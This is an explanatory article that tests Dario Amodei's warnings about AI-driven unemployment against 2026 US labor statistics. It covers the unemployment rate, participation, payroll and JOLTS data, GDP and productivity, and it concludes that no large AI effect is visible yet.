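# US labor market data in 2026 measured against Dario Amodei's Davos unemployment warning

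## What Amodei said in Davos and which figures can test it

Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned since May 2025 that AI could put large numbers of office workers out of work within a few years. In January 2026, at the annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland, he said that an economy could grow very fast and have 10% unemployment at the same time. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. How far that figure counts against him depends on what he predicted and for when. He has made several forecasts with different dates, and they are easy to confuse.

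### The interview of 20 January 2026

The 10% unemployment figure comes from a conversation with *The Wall Street Journal*, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* dates to Tuesday 20 January. Chiang gives a full machine transcript in *Read With Me*. The interviewer opened by asking whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei said no, and took the economy as one example of the risks. "The signature of this technology", he said, is that it will lead to very high growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) "and potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". He said that "five or 10% GDP growth" together with 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", but had never happened before.

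Amodei's statement describes a possibility and gives no date or probability, so no unemployment figure from 2026 can contradict it. He was urging governments to prepare, so he plainly meant more than a bare possibility. But he put "potentially" before the unemployment, while he stated the growth without qualification.

His history needs a small correction. US output grew by roughly 9 to 13% a year from 1934 to 1936, while unemployment was still very high, because the economy was recovering from the Depression. Unemployment rising to 10% during a boom would be new. Testing the Davos claim therefore requires both the unemployment rate and GDP growth after inflation, which in the US has usually been 2 to 3% a year in recent decades. Unemployment reaching 10% in an ordinary recession would do little to support him.

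Amodei thought the combination likely enough to mention, and he supported that view with examples from his own company. Some of Anthropic's engineering leads had told him that they no longer wrote code; they let Claude Opus 4.5 write it and edited the result. The company had built a new product, Claude Cowork, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. He acknowledged that an engineer who does only 10% of the old work still has a job, but said "that's not going to last forever". He said software might become almost free while careers that people had built over decades disappeared. He also expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in what he called the knowledge work economy, because robotics is advancing more slowly. If he is right about that, office employment should fall behind other employment, which can be checked even while total unemployment stays low.

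### Three other forecasts

The forecast that gives both a number and a deadline for unemployment predates Davos. On 28 May 2025, after an interview at Amodei's San Francisco office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% in the next one to five years. The article also quoted him imagining a country where cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs", which it described as one very possible scenario in his mind. Taken literally, that 20% is a share of all people, not an unemployment rate. Around 40% of Americans aged 16 and over have no job today, but most of them are retired, studying or caring for someone, and very few count as unemployed.

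The same sentence in Axios also contained a forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. These are office and professional jobs open to people with little experience, and the article named technology, finance, law and consulting. Readers often treat this forecast and the unemployment forecast as the same, but a rough calculation suggests that half of these jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%. Suppose they make up a tenth of all employment, though there is no agreed count. Of every 100 people working or looking for work, 96 now have jobs, so between nine and ten would hold entry-level white-collar jobs. If half of those jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to just under 9%. In practice many would find other work, so the rise would be smaller.

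The article also described the stages in which its interviewees feared this would happen. Companies would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI. If that order is right, hiring should weaken well before layoffs rise.

Amodei returned to his jobs forecast on a panel with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. The Forum's transcript has the full exchange. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei of his forecast about entry-level jobs, then told Hassabis that there had so far been no "discernible impact on the labour market". She said US unemployment had edged up, but the studies she had seen attributed that to overhiring after the pandemic. If anything, she said, firms were hiring people to build AI.

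Hassabis mostly agreed with her about the near term. He expected AI to follow the usual pattern of new technologies, disrupting some jobs and creating more valuable ones, though he thought 2026 might bring the first effects on junior roles and internships. He said he could feel some of this at his own company, "maybe like a slowdown in hiring". He thought students who became very good with AI tools might more than make up for it. He said nobody knows what happens after AI reaches human level across the board.

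Minton Beddoes then asked Amodei whether the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs would take longer than he had thought. He said his view was about the same. He agreed that there had been no effect when he first gave the warning, and said he had never claimed there was. Now he saw "just a little beginnings of it" in software, including at Anthropic, where he could foresee needing fewer junior staff and, later, fewer intermediate staff. He said AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, but that removing half of junior office jobs could take up to five because there is a lag and labor markets adapt. As an example, he said that 80% of people once farmed, and that later workers moved into factories and then offices. He worried that AI would at some point exceed that ability to adapt.

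On the panel, Amodei reaffirmed his forecast about entry-level jobs, but unemployment of 10 to 20% did not come up. The only dated forecast of the unemployment rate therefore comes from a May 2025 paraphrase, and he gave no date for the 10% figure he stated himself in Davos.

Amodei gave the shortest deadline of all on the same panel. Asked whether AI would soon match Nobel laureates across many fields, he said that models might be "six to 12 months away" from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end. The remark was part of an argument about how fast AI can help build better AI. He was forecasting what models can do, and did not say that software engineers would be out of work by January 2027. Early in 2025 he had made a similar forecast, that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay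 on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, pointed out that this turned out largely true at Anthropic, but that at most other businesses the share was 20 to 40% in January 2026 and rising. The same gap between a leading lab and the average employer will matter for jobs.

| Where he made the claim | What he predicted | By when | What tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* interview, 20 January 2026 | GDP growth of 5 or 10% together with 10% unemployment is possible | No date | The unemployment rate and GDP growth after inflation, over the same period |
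| Axios, 28 May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10 to 20% | One to five years: May 2026 to May 2030 | The unemployment rate |
| Axios, 28 May 2025; reaffirmed on the Davos panel | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | One to five years: May 2026 to May 2030 | No official series exists; researchers use workers' ages, job titles or the experience that job advertisements ask for |
| Davos panel, January 2026 | AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work | Six to twelve months: July 2026 to January 2027 | Tests of AI models and records of who writes the code; employment of programmers shows only the consequence |

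The window for the one-to-five-year forecasts depends on when the count starts. On the panel, Amodei counted from his earlier statement, saying "One to five years as of six months ago", though the Axios article was nearly eight months old by then. Counted from the article's publication, the window runs from late May 2026 to late May 2030. By early December 2026, about six months of it had passed and almost three and a half years remained. A count starting in Davos would instead give a window from January 2027 to January 2031, which includes no figures from 2026.

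On either count, data from 2026 can test only part of the forecast. They can rule out the fastest version, in which unemployment reaches 10% within about a year of May 2025, and they can show whether the early signs that he and others described, above all weaker hiring of junior office workers, have appeared and are growing. They cannot show what will happen by 2030. Even if unemployment is low then, he could still say that he had described a risk, because he said "could" throughout.

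### What he has said since

Six days after the interview, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Kahn, it repeated the forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and said that AI as capable as any human would arrive within two. It attributed the gap between those timelines to slow adoption, as Amodei had on the panel. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, quotes another passage, in which Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people from less skilled work first and more skilled work later. The result could be a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or on very low wages. Only the unemployed members of that group would raise the unemployment rate, because people on very low wages still count as employed.

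By spring his tone had changed. On 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic press event in New York, he appeared with Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase. "If you automate 90% of the job", Amodei said, people do the remaining 10%, and that part grows to fill their time, which multiplies what they produce. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a new narrative. The change was partial at most, because Amodei went on to say that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the resulting strain on the system might cause a "big disruption".

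Amodei was gloomier again the next month. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite all efforts to prevent it. He said the loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. The essay gave no figure or year. The May 2025 forecasts were about how high unemployment might go and how soon, but here, as in the January essay with its lasting underclass, he worried that the damage might be permanent. Testing that would take years of data, because a lasting decline and a temporary one can look exactly alike in their early months.

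A policy paper published alongside it did give numbers. Anthropic (2026) set out what the US government should do in three planning scenarios: unemployment of about 5% with a lot of movement between jobs, about 10%, which the paper labels "recession-level disruption", and a rate above all historical peaks. The scenarios have no dates or probabilities, and the company wrote that it could not forecast AI's abilities with confidence even a few years ahead. The unemployment rate in November 2026 was lower than in the mildest scenario.

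Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has made a forecast that is easier to check than Amodei's. His July 2026 essay reviewed 18 months of the company's research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, "at least not because of AI". Lichtenberg saw a sharp tension between the two men. They do differ in tone, but both could turn out right, because McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's window to May 2030. They also agree on where to look first: McCrory reported that hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had softened over the past year.

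The most recent warning was reported on November 25, 2026. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) says that AI could replace "growing numbers" of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. That is vaguer than "half", and five years counted from the report would end in November 2031, a year and a half after the original deadline. But the wording is a journalist's summary, so it is weak evidence that Amodei has lowered his estimate or moved his date.

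### How the US counts the unemployed

In the Davos interview, Amodei said that until people can measure the shape of the economic transition, "any policy is going to be blind". Anthropic's paper proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, on the grounds that it is "widely understood, regularly measured" and a direct sign of the labor market's health. The rate is certainly measured regularly, but it is less clear that it is widely understood, because the official definition is narrower than most people expect.

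The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, sorts people aged 16 and over into three groups, excluding those in the military or in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. A person who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. A person who had no work that week is unemployed if they were available for it and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks, for example by sending an application rather than just reading job ads. People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed even if they aren't looking for work. Everyone else is outside the labor force. The definition doesn't depend on unemployment benefits, so a graduate who has never had a job and can't claim benefits is unemployed as long as she is applying for work.

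The labor force is the employed and the unemployed together, and the rate is

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

A second ratio, the participation rate, is the labor force as a share of everyone aged 16 and over whom the survey covers.

A small example shows how the unemployment and participation rates work together. In a town with 160 adults, 96 have jobs, 4 are looking for one and 60 are doing neither. The labor force is 100, unemployment is 4% and participation is 62.5%, fairly close to the current US figures. If AI takes six of the jobs and all six people look for new ones without success, there are 10 unemployed in a labor force of 100, and unemployment rises to 10%. If all six instead retire early or go back to college, there are still 4 unemployed, but in a labor force of 94. Unemployment is then about 4.3%, while participation drops to just under 59%.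 If all six find worse jobs at lower pay, neither rate changes.

So the same loss of jobs can give a rate of 10%, 4.3% or 4%, depending on what people do next, which is a good reason not to judge the warning by the headline rate alone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a short summary of the company's proposals, calls high unemployment the strongest signal that many people are missing out on AI's gains, but it also advises governments to watch participation, wages, underemployment and workers' share of national income. Underemployment means having less work, or less suitable work, than one wants. The Bureau publishes a broader rate that also includes part-timers who want full-time hours and some people who want a job but have stopped looking. Neither rate includes people who work full time in jobs below their qualifications, such as a law graduate working in a bar.

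### Two surveys and their revisions

The figures come from two monthly surveys, and the Bureau usually releases both on the same morning. Interviewers for the household survey ask roughly 60,000 households who worked, who looked for work and what kind of job each person does. The Bureau uses the answers to calculate the unemployment rate and the participation rate. For the payroll survey, roughly 120,000 businesses and government agencies report how many people are on their payrolls, which produces the number in headlines such as "the economy added 100,000 jobs".

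The two surveys can disagree. The payroll survey leaves out the self-employed and counts jobs, so a nurse who works at two hospitals appears twice. The household survey counts each person once. Payroll jobs can therefore fall in a month when unemployment is flat or falling, particularly if some people leave the labor force.

AI changes the work of particular occupations, such as programmers or paralegals, but the payroll survey records only the employer's industry, so a software developer and a teller at the same bank count toward the same total. The household survey asks about occupation and age, but its sample is thin for groups as small as programmers under 25. Even for the whole country, a monthly change of 0.1 percentage points in the unemployment rate is within the survey's margin of error. A rise from 4% to 10% would be obvious, but its first small step could go unnoticed. Because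 of these limits, several researchers have turned to private payroll records and job advertisements.

The surveys also differ in how much their figures change after publication. The Bureau revises each month's payroll number twice in the next two months, as late replies from employers arrive. Once a year it also corrects the whole series against a nearly complete count of jobs from employers' unemployment insurance records, which can add or remove hundreds of thousands of jobs. The unemployment rate changes much less. The Bureau does not revise it for late answers. It does recalculate the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as holiday hiring, once a year, but this seldom changes a month's rate by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The unemployment rates for 2026 are therefore close to final, while the job counts for the autumn are provisional.

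Neither survey records whether a person lost a job because of AI. To look for a connection, economists use AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or how much of it people already use AI for. A high score does not mean that jobs are disappearing. McCrory, for instance, bases his score on the share of a job's tasks that people use Claude to automate, then compares unemployment among workers with high and low shares.

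## The unemployment rate in 2026 and its distance from 10%

US unemployment fell from 4.3% in January 2026 to 4.0% in November. It had risen from 4.0% to about 4.5% during 2025, and the latest published figure when Amodei spoke in Davos was 4.4%. The rate has since moved further from 10%. The monthly figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The payroll column includes the revisions that BLS published on 4 December.

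| Month (2026) | Unemployment rate | Change in payroll jobs | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.3% | +160,000 | 62.1% |
| February | 4.4% | −156,000 | 62.0% |
| March | 4.3% | +214,000 | 61.9% |
| April | 4.3% | +148,000 | 61.8% |
| May | 4.3% | +63,000 | 61.8% |
| June | 4.2% | +31,000 | 61.5% |
| July | 4.1% | −10,000 | 61.4% |
| August | 4.1% | +186,000 | 61.6% |
| September | 4.2% | +3,000 | 61.8% |
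| October | 4.1% | +144,000 | 61.9% |
| November | 4.0% | −6,000 | 61.8% |

Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month, a pace that Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) describes as lackluster compared with earlier years. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in November, but employers cut 6,000. BLS also revised its September figure down by 57,000 jobs and its October figure down by 21,000, a total of 78,000.

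Monthly job gains have been revised both up and down. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) first put August's gain at 162,000, and the figure is now 186,000. September's gain was revised from 60,000 to 3,000, which is a good reason not to read much into November's loss of 6,000. BLS called November payrolls "essentially unchanged", as Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reported.

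### Ten million more unemployed

BLS counted 6.9 million unemployed people in November. At an unemployment rate of 4.0%, that implies a labor force of about 172 million, which is slightly too high because the rate is rounded. The economist Guy Berger puts the rate at 4.03% in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), which gives 171 million, and the official labor force count for February, quoted on the blog MishTalk, was 170.5 million. Ten percent of any of these figures is about 17 million, so if the labor force stayed the same size, 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work than in November. About one in sixteen people who now have jobs would have to lose them and not find other work.

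Amodei's window for 10 to 20% unemployment, counted from the Axios article, ends in late May 2030, 42 months after November 2026. For the rate to reach 10% by then, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month on average. The rate rose by half a percentage point in 2025, and at that pace it would take twelve years to go from 4% to 10%.

Unemployment rarely rises at a steady pace, though. It has reached 10% in three episodes since the monthly series began in 1948:

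- **1982.** The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised interest rates very high to bring down inflation. Unemployment went from 7.2% in July 1981 to 10.1% in September 1982, peaked at 10.8% at the end of that year and stayed above 10% until June 1983.
- **2009.** After the housing bust and the financial crisis, the rate touched 10.0% for a single month, October 2009. It had been 4.4% in May 2007.
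- **2020.** The pandemic closed workplaces, and unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. It was back under 10% by August.

Unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007, a rate close to today's, to 10% in 2009. That took 29 months, so a rise of six points in 42 months is well within what a severe recession can cause. The episode also shows that a low rate is a poor guide to future unemployment, since nobody could have predicted the next two years from the 4.4% rate.

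In all three cases, output fell first. Fast growth and 10% unemployment briefly coincided in the second quarter of 1983, when the economy grew at an annual rate of more than 9% while unemployment was still just above 10%. But, as in the 1930s, the earlier slump had caused that unemployment.

### How the rate can fall for a bad reason

The rate fell in November mainly because people left the labor force. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Welcome to the new zero'*, cites Ariane Curtis of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that the household survey showed only 22,000 more people in work, while the labor force shrank by 178,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by about 200,000. If those 178,000 people had stayed in the labor force without jobs, the rate would have remained at 4.1%.

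The yearly figure looks more alarming. The labor force shrank by 1 million over twelve months, as Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports. Suppose that all of those people had stayed and were looking for work in vain. There would be 7.9 million unemployed in a labor force of 173 million:

7.9 ÷ 173 × 100 ≈ 4.6%

On that reckoning unemployment would have edged up since November 2025, when it was 4.5%, instead of falling by half a point.

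However, the million people most likely never left the labor force. Each January, BLS switches the household survey to new Census Bureau population estimates without correcting the earlier months, so lower estimates make the labor force appear to shrink. BLS warned that its household figures from January 2026 onward would "not be strictly comparable" with those for December 2025 and before. It also produced alternative figures that smooth out the break, described in its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026). In that series, according to Berger, the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year. That is slower than the year before, when it grew by more than a million. New population estimates are due within weeks and could change the answer again.

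Starting the comparison in January 2026 avoids the break. Participation fell from 62.1% in January to 61.8% in November, a difference of roughly 800,000 people in an adult population of about 275 million. If all of them had stayed in the labor force without finding a job, unemployment would now be about 4.5%, slightly above its January level. The share of adults with a job was 59.3% in November, and the January rates imply 59.4%, so the lower unemployment rate does not reflect a larger share of Americans in work. Participation fell until July and has since recovered more than half of the loss, while unemployment held steady or fell a little. People leaving the labor force can therefore help explain the first half of the year but not the months since July.

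Departures from the labor force do not appear large enough to hide the unemployment Amodei warned about. For the true rate to be 10% today, the count would have to be missing more than 11 million people who want work. In August, BLS found 5.7 million people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job, including many who had not looked for a long time or could not have started one. Adding all of them to the unemployed gives a rate of 7.2%, and even that is a very generous count, because millions of people fall into this group in good years too.

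### Why the labor force has almost stopped growing

Economists mostly explain the slowdown by ageing and immigration, neither of which has much to do with AI. Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, writes that labor force growth slowed from 2% a year to around half a percent as baby boomers retired. He also says that the labor force has been shrinking since January 2025, which is true of the official series, but that series has the problem Berger describes. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Immigration and Changes in Labor Force Demographics*, too few native-born Americans have turned 16 since 2012 to replace those who die or age out of the working-age population, so growth has depended on immigrants.

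Immigration to the US has fallen sharply. In Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson estimate that more people left the US than arrived in 2025, and that the same is likely in 2026. Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, reports their ranges as a net loss of 70,000 to 260,000 people in 2025 and 340,000 to 890,000 in 2026. The main cause in 2025 was a drop in arrivals, from about 4.7 million to 2.6 million. These estimates are uncertain. Kolko, in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates*, notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which produces economic forecasts for Congress, estimated a net gain of 408,000 people for 2025 because it assumed fewer deportations and departures.

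Discouragement is the explanation that would matter most for Amodei's warning, because people who lost their jobs to AI and stopped looking for work would no longer count as unemployed. BLS counts people as discouraged if they want a job, are available for one and have looked in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is none for them. There were 441,000 of them in August, equal to about a quarter of a percent of the labor force, and the number had changed little. The count misses people who no longer say they want a job, which can include a 60-year-old bookkeeper who retires early or a graduate who goes back to college because nobody will hire her. Still, if a large number of people had given up looking, the count should have risen at least somewhat.

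When the labor force grows slowly, job growth can be weak without raising the unemployment rate. Break-even job growth is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep that rate steady. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper that Lichtenberg cites, it peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023, fell to 10,000 by July 2025, and was slightly below zero for the rest of that year. Other estimates are higher: the Kansas City Fed's is 77,000, Oxford Economics' was about 50,000 in August, and Edelberg and her colleagues' is 20,000.

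Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, just below the Kansas City estimate, so by that estimate unemployment should have risen slightly. It fell instead, which suggests that the lower estimates are more accurate, though the payroll figures may still change. An unemployment rate of 4.0% is therefore weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it would have been in 2023, when adding only 71,000 jobs a month would not have kept unemployment from rising.

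Wolfers notes that immigrants also create jobs, because they spend money and start businesses. With more immigrants, both the labor force and the payroll figures would have grown faster, so it would be wrong to conclude that immigration has simply hidden the effect of AI.

### Two readings of the November report

Economists disagreed sharply about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong" in a note that Rainey quotes. He thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so employers can't add many more. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank expects unemployment to fall below 4% in 2027 if job growth continues on trend. But Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union found the report "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, wrote in *A weakening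 labor market* that the unemployment rate had fallen for the "wrong" reasons.

If workers were as scarce as Weinberg says, employers should be bidding up wages, but they are not. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0% in the year to November, down from 3.9% a year earlier, while inflation was nearly 4%. Berger's figure is higher, an annual rate of 3.65% over the latest three months, but still below inflation. Gould's point about people leaving the labor force, however, rests on one month of a noisy survey, and participation in November was the same as in September.

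Berger advises looking at several reports together. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the latest three months, and unemployment fell by about a tenth of a point. He calls this a job market that is slowly getting better. Dean Baker, co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 jobs a month is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. Gould cites the same number as a sign of weakness. Both can be right, because job growth can be low for people looking for work and still be enough to keep the rate from rising. None of the three describes a labor market heading toward 10% unemployment.

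### Underemployment, long searches and people in their prime working years

BLS's broader unemployment rate, U-6, also counts part-timers who want full-time hours and people "marginally attached" to the labor force. The marginally attached want a job and have looked for one in the past year, but not in the past four weeks. In August, 7.0 million people were unemployed, 4.4 million were working part-time but wanted full-time hours, and 1.7 million were marginally attached. Together, these 13.1 million people were about 7.6% of the labor force plus the marginally attached. U-6 was about 17% in October 2009, when the headline rate reached 10%.

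Long-term unemployment looks worse. In November, about 1.9 million people, 28% of the unemployed, had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more. That share is high for a time when unemployment is 4%. Lichtenberg reports that Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed called it the highest outside a recession since 1950. That can't be right if "recession" has its usual meaning, because the share was above 40% in 2010 and 2011, after the recession had officially ended.

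Berger thinks the figure is misleading. The fall in unemployment over the past year came almost entirely among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less. With fewer of them in the count, the long-term share rises even though the number of long-term unemployed hasn't grown. In August there were also 1.9 million long-term unemployed, and they made up 27.0% of the unemployed. His arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain why people who have been searching for months haven't yet benefited from a better job market, as they should. That is consistent with employers keeping their current staff and being slow to hire, but it isn't evidence either way on whether AI is the reason.

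The best single check on the effect of ageing is the employment rate among people aged 25 to 54, because most of them have finished their education and few have retired. In November 80.7% of them had a job, only slightly below the January figure of 80.9%, which the research group Employ America reported as the highest since the pandemic. If AI were already putting people out of work on a large scale, this rate should have fallen further, whether those people kept looking for work or gave up. The rate does not cover people under 25, whom Amodei expected to suffer first.

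### Growth and productivity

The other half of the Davos scenario was GDP growth of 5 or 10%. Inflation-adjusted US GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if a quarter's pace lasted a whole year; the economy grew by a little over 1% between the second quarter and the third. Over the two quarters, the annual rate was about 3.2%.

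Third-quarter growth was strong by recent standards. BEA first estimated it at 3.4%, then raised that to 4.3% in November. A separate estimate based on incomes instead of spending gives 4.4%, so the high figure is probably not a measurement error. But single fast quarters are common. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. Amodei was talking about sustained growth of 5% or more.

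AI contributed to the growth. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in AI and software. A narrower measure, consumer spending plus private fixed investment, rose at a 5.8% rate, above Amodei's lower figure. That measure counts what Americans buy, including servers and chips made abroad, so it overstates what the US economy produced. Building data centers also adds to output while employing people, whereas Amodei expected growth from AI doing work that people now do. That kind of growth should show up in productivity, the output per hour worked.

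Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported on 5 November. BLS calculated that figure before the GDP revision, so the next estimate will probably be higher. Quarterly productivity growth varies even more than GDP growth, so the change over a full year is a better guide. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put that change at 2.1%, close to the average since the late 1940s.

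GDP growth is roughly growth in output per worker plus growth in the number of workers. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% by May 2030 and the labor force stayed the same size, employment would shrink by about 1.8% a year. Amodei's combination of high unemployment and fast GDP growth would then require output per worker to grow by nearly 7% a year for GDP to grow by 5%, or by about 12% for GDP to grow by 10%. Growth in output per worker hasn't averaged half of the lower figure in any decade since the Second World War.

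## Layoffs and hiring: how unemployment rises

Unemployment could rise from 4% to 10% without a wave of layoffs. Every month millions of Americans leave or lose jobs and millions start new ones, and the unemployment rate depends on the balance between the two. If employers hired far fewer job seekers, the rate would rise even though nearly everyone with a job kept it. Checking Amodei's warning therefore means looking at hiring as well as layoffs.

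### The arithmetic of two flows

Economists describe the balance with two monthly rates. The separation rate, s, is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs in a month. The job-finding rate, f, is the share of unemployed people who find one. If E people are employed and U are unemployed, then sE people become unemployed each month and fU go back to work. Unemployment stops changing when those two numbers are equal, so sE = fU. Dividing both sides by the labor force, E + U, gives s(1 − u) = fu, where u is the unemployment rate, and therefore

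u = s ÷ (s + f)

With s at 1% and f at 24%, the unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. In November 2026 about 164 million Americans had jobs and 6.9 million were unemployed, so at these rates roughly 1.65 million people would move from employment to unemployment each month, and about as many would move back.

For unemployment to settle at 10%, either s would have to rise to about 2.7% or f would have to fall to 9%, though a combination of smaller changes in both could also produce that rate. The average search lasts 1 ÷ f months, so people can spend very different lengths of time looking for work at the same unemployment rate.

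| Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployment settles at | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 4% | 4 months |
| 0.5% | 12% | 4% | 8 months |
| 2.7% | 24% | 10% | 4 months |
| 1.5% | 13.5% | 10% | 7 months |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 11 months |

A rise in s to 2.7% would be obvious, because about 2.7 million more people would lose their jobs every month. A fall in f to 9% would be much harder to notice. In the first month, about a million fewer unemployed people than usual would find work, and layoffs would not change. Unemployment would also rise more slowly. The gap between the current rate and its resting level shrinks each month by the fraction s + f, so the rise in s would bring unemployment to about 9% within six months, while the fall in f would bring it to 6.8% in that time and 8.3% after a year.

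The separation rate in this formula has to exclude people who go straight from one job to another. A nurse who leaves one hospital on Friday and starts at another on Monday counts as a separation in employers' records, though she was never unemployed. Those records show about 3.3% of jobs ending each month. Using that figure in the formula with f at 24% would give an unemployment rate of 12%, three times the real one.

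The formula also ignores people who enter or leave the labor force. A graduate looking for a first job becomes unemployed without having lost a job. Suppose that new job seekers equal to 0.2% of the labor force, about 340,000 people, arrive each month and the same number of workers retire. With s at 1% and f at 24%, unemployment settles at 1.2 ÷ 25, or 4.8%, although nobody's risk of losing a job has changed. People who give up looking for work lower the unemployment rate.

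Unemployed people also don't all have the same chance of finding a job. If they all had a 24% chance each month, about 18% would have been searching for 27 weeks or more. The actual share in November was 28%. Either the average chance is lower than 24% or some people's chances are much worse than others', and probably both.

### Hires, quits and layoffs in 2026

To measure job turnover, the government surveys about 21,000 workplaces each month on how many jobs they have open, how many people they hired and how many left. In this survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), it sorts departures into three groups: quits; layoffs and discharges, which include firings; and a small remainder, mostly retirements and transfers.

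The figures below are in millions, as first published. Most come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly releases, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The October totals come from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The October quits and layoffs are approximations based on the rates in Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*.

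| Month | Openings | Hires | All separations | Quits | Layoffs and discharges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| June 2026 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| July 2026 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
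| October 2026 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 | about 3.3 | about 1.6 | Newsroom America; Irwin |

Layoffs stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 million in all of these months. In October employers laid off 1% of their workers, a rate Irwin describes as near historic lows. If AI were raising unemployment through layoffs, the increase would appear first in these figures, which have stayed flat.

Hiring was flat too, but at a low level. Employers hired 3.4% of their workforce in October, roughly the same rate as in 2013, when unemployment was still around 7%. Employment can hold steady with so little hiring today because so few people are losing their jobs. In October, there were more than 5 million hires and more than 5 million departures, for a net gain of only 144,000 jobs. If employers had hired 5% fewer people while departures stayed the same, there would have been a net loss of about 126,000 jobs.

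Job openings are the part of the survey that improved. The openings rate, which is vacancies as a share of filled and vacant jobs combined, fell from 7.5% in March 2022 to 4% in December 2025, then recovered to 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Openings that month rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Together, these gains exceed the net increase of 214,000, so openings elsewhere must have fallen. Irwin points out that these white-collar fields have had weak job creation and seem most vulnerable to AI.

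This does not fit well with the sequence Axios reported in May 2025, in which companies would first stop opening new positions. It also does not fit well with a Goldman Sachs memo from late October, which warned that AI's effect on the labor market had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). But the survey does not separate junior openings from senior ones, and a single month's figures for one industry are noisy.

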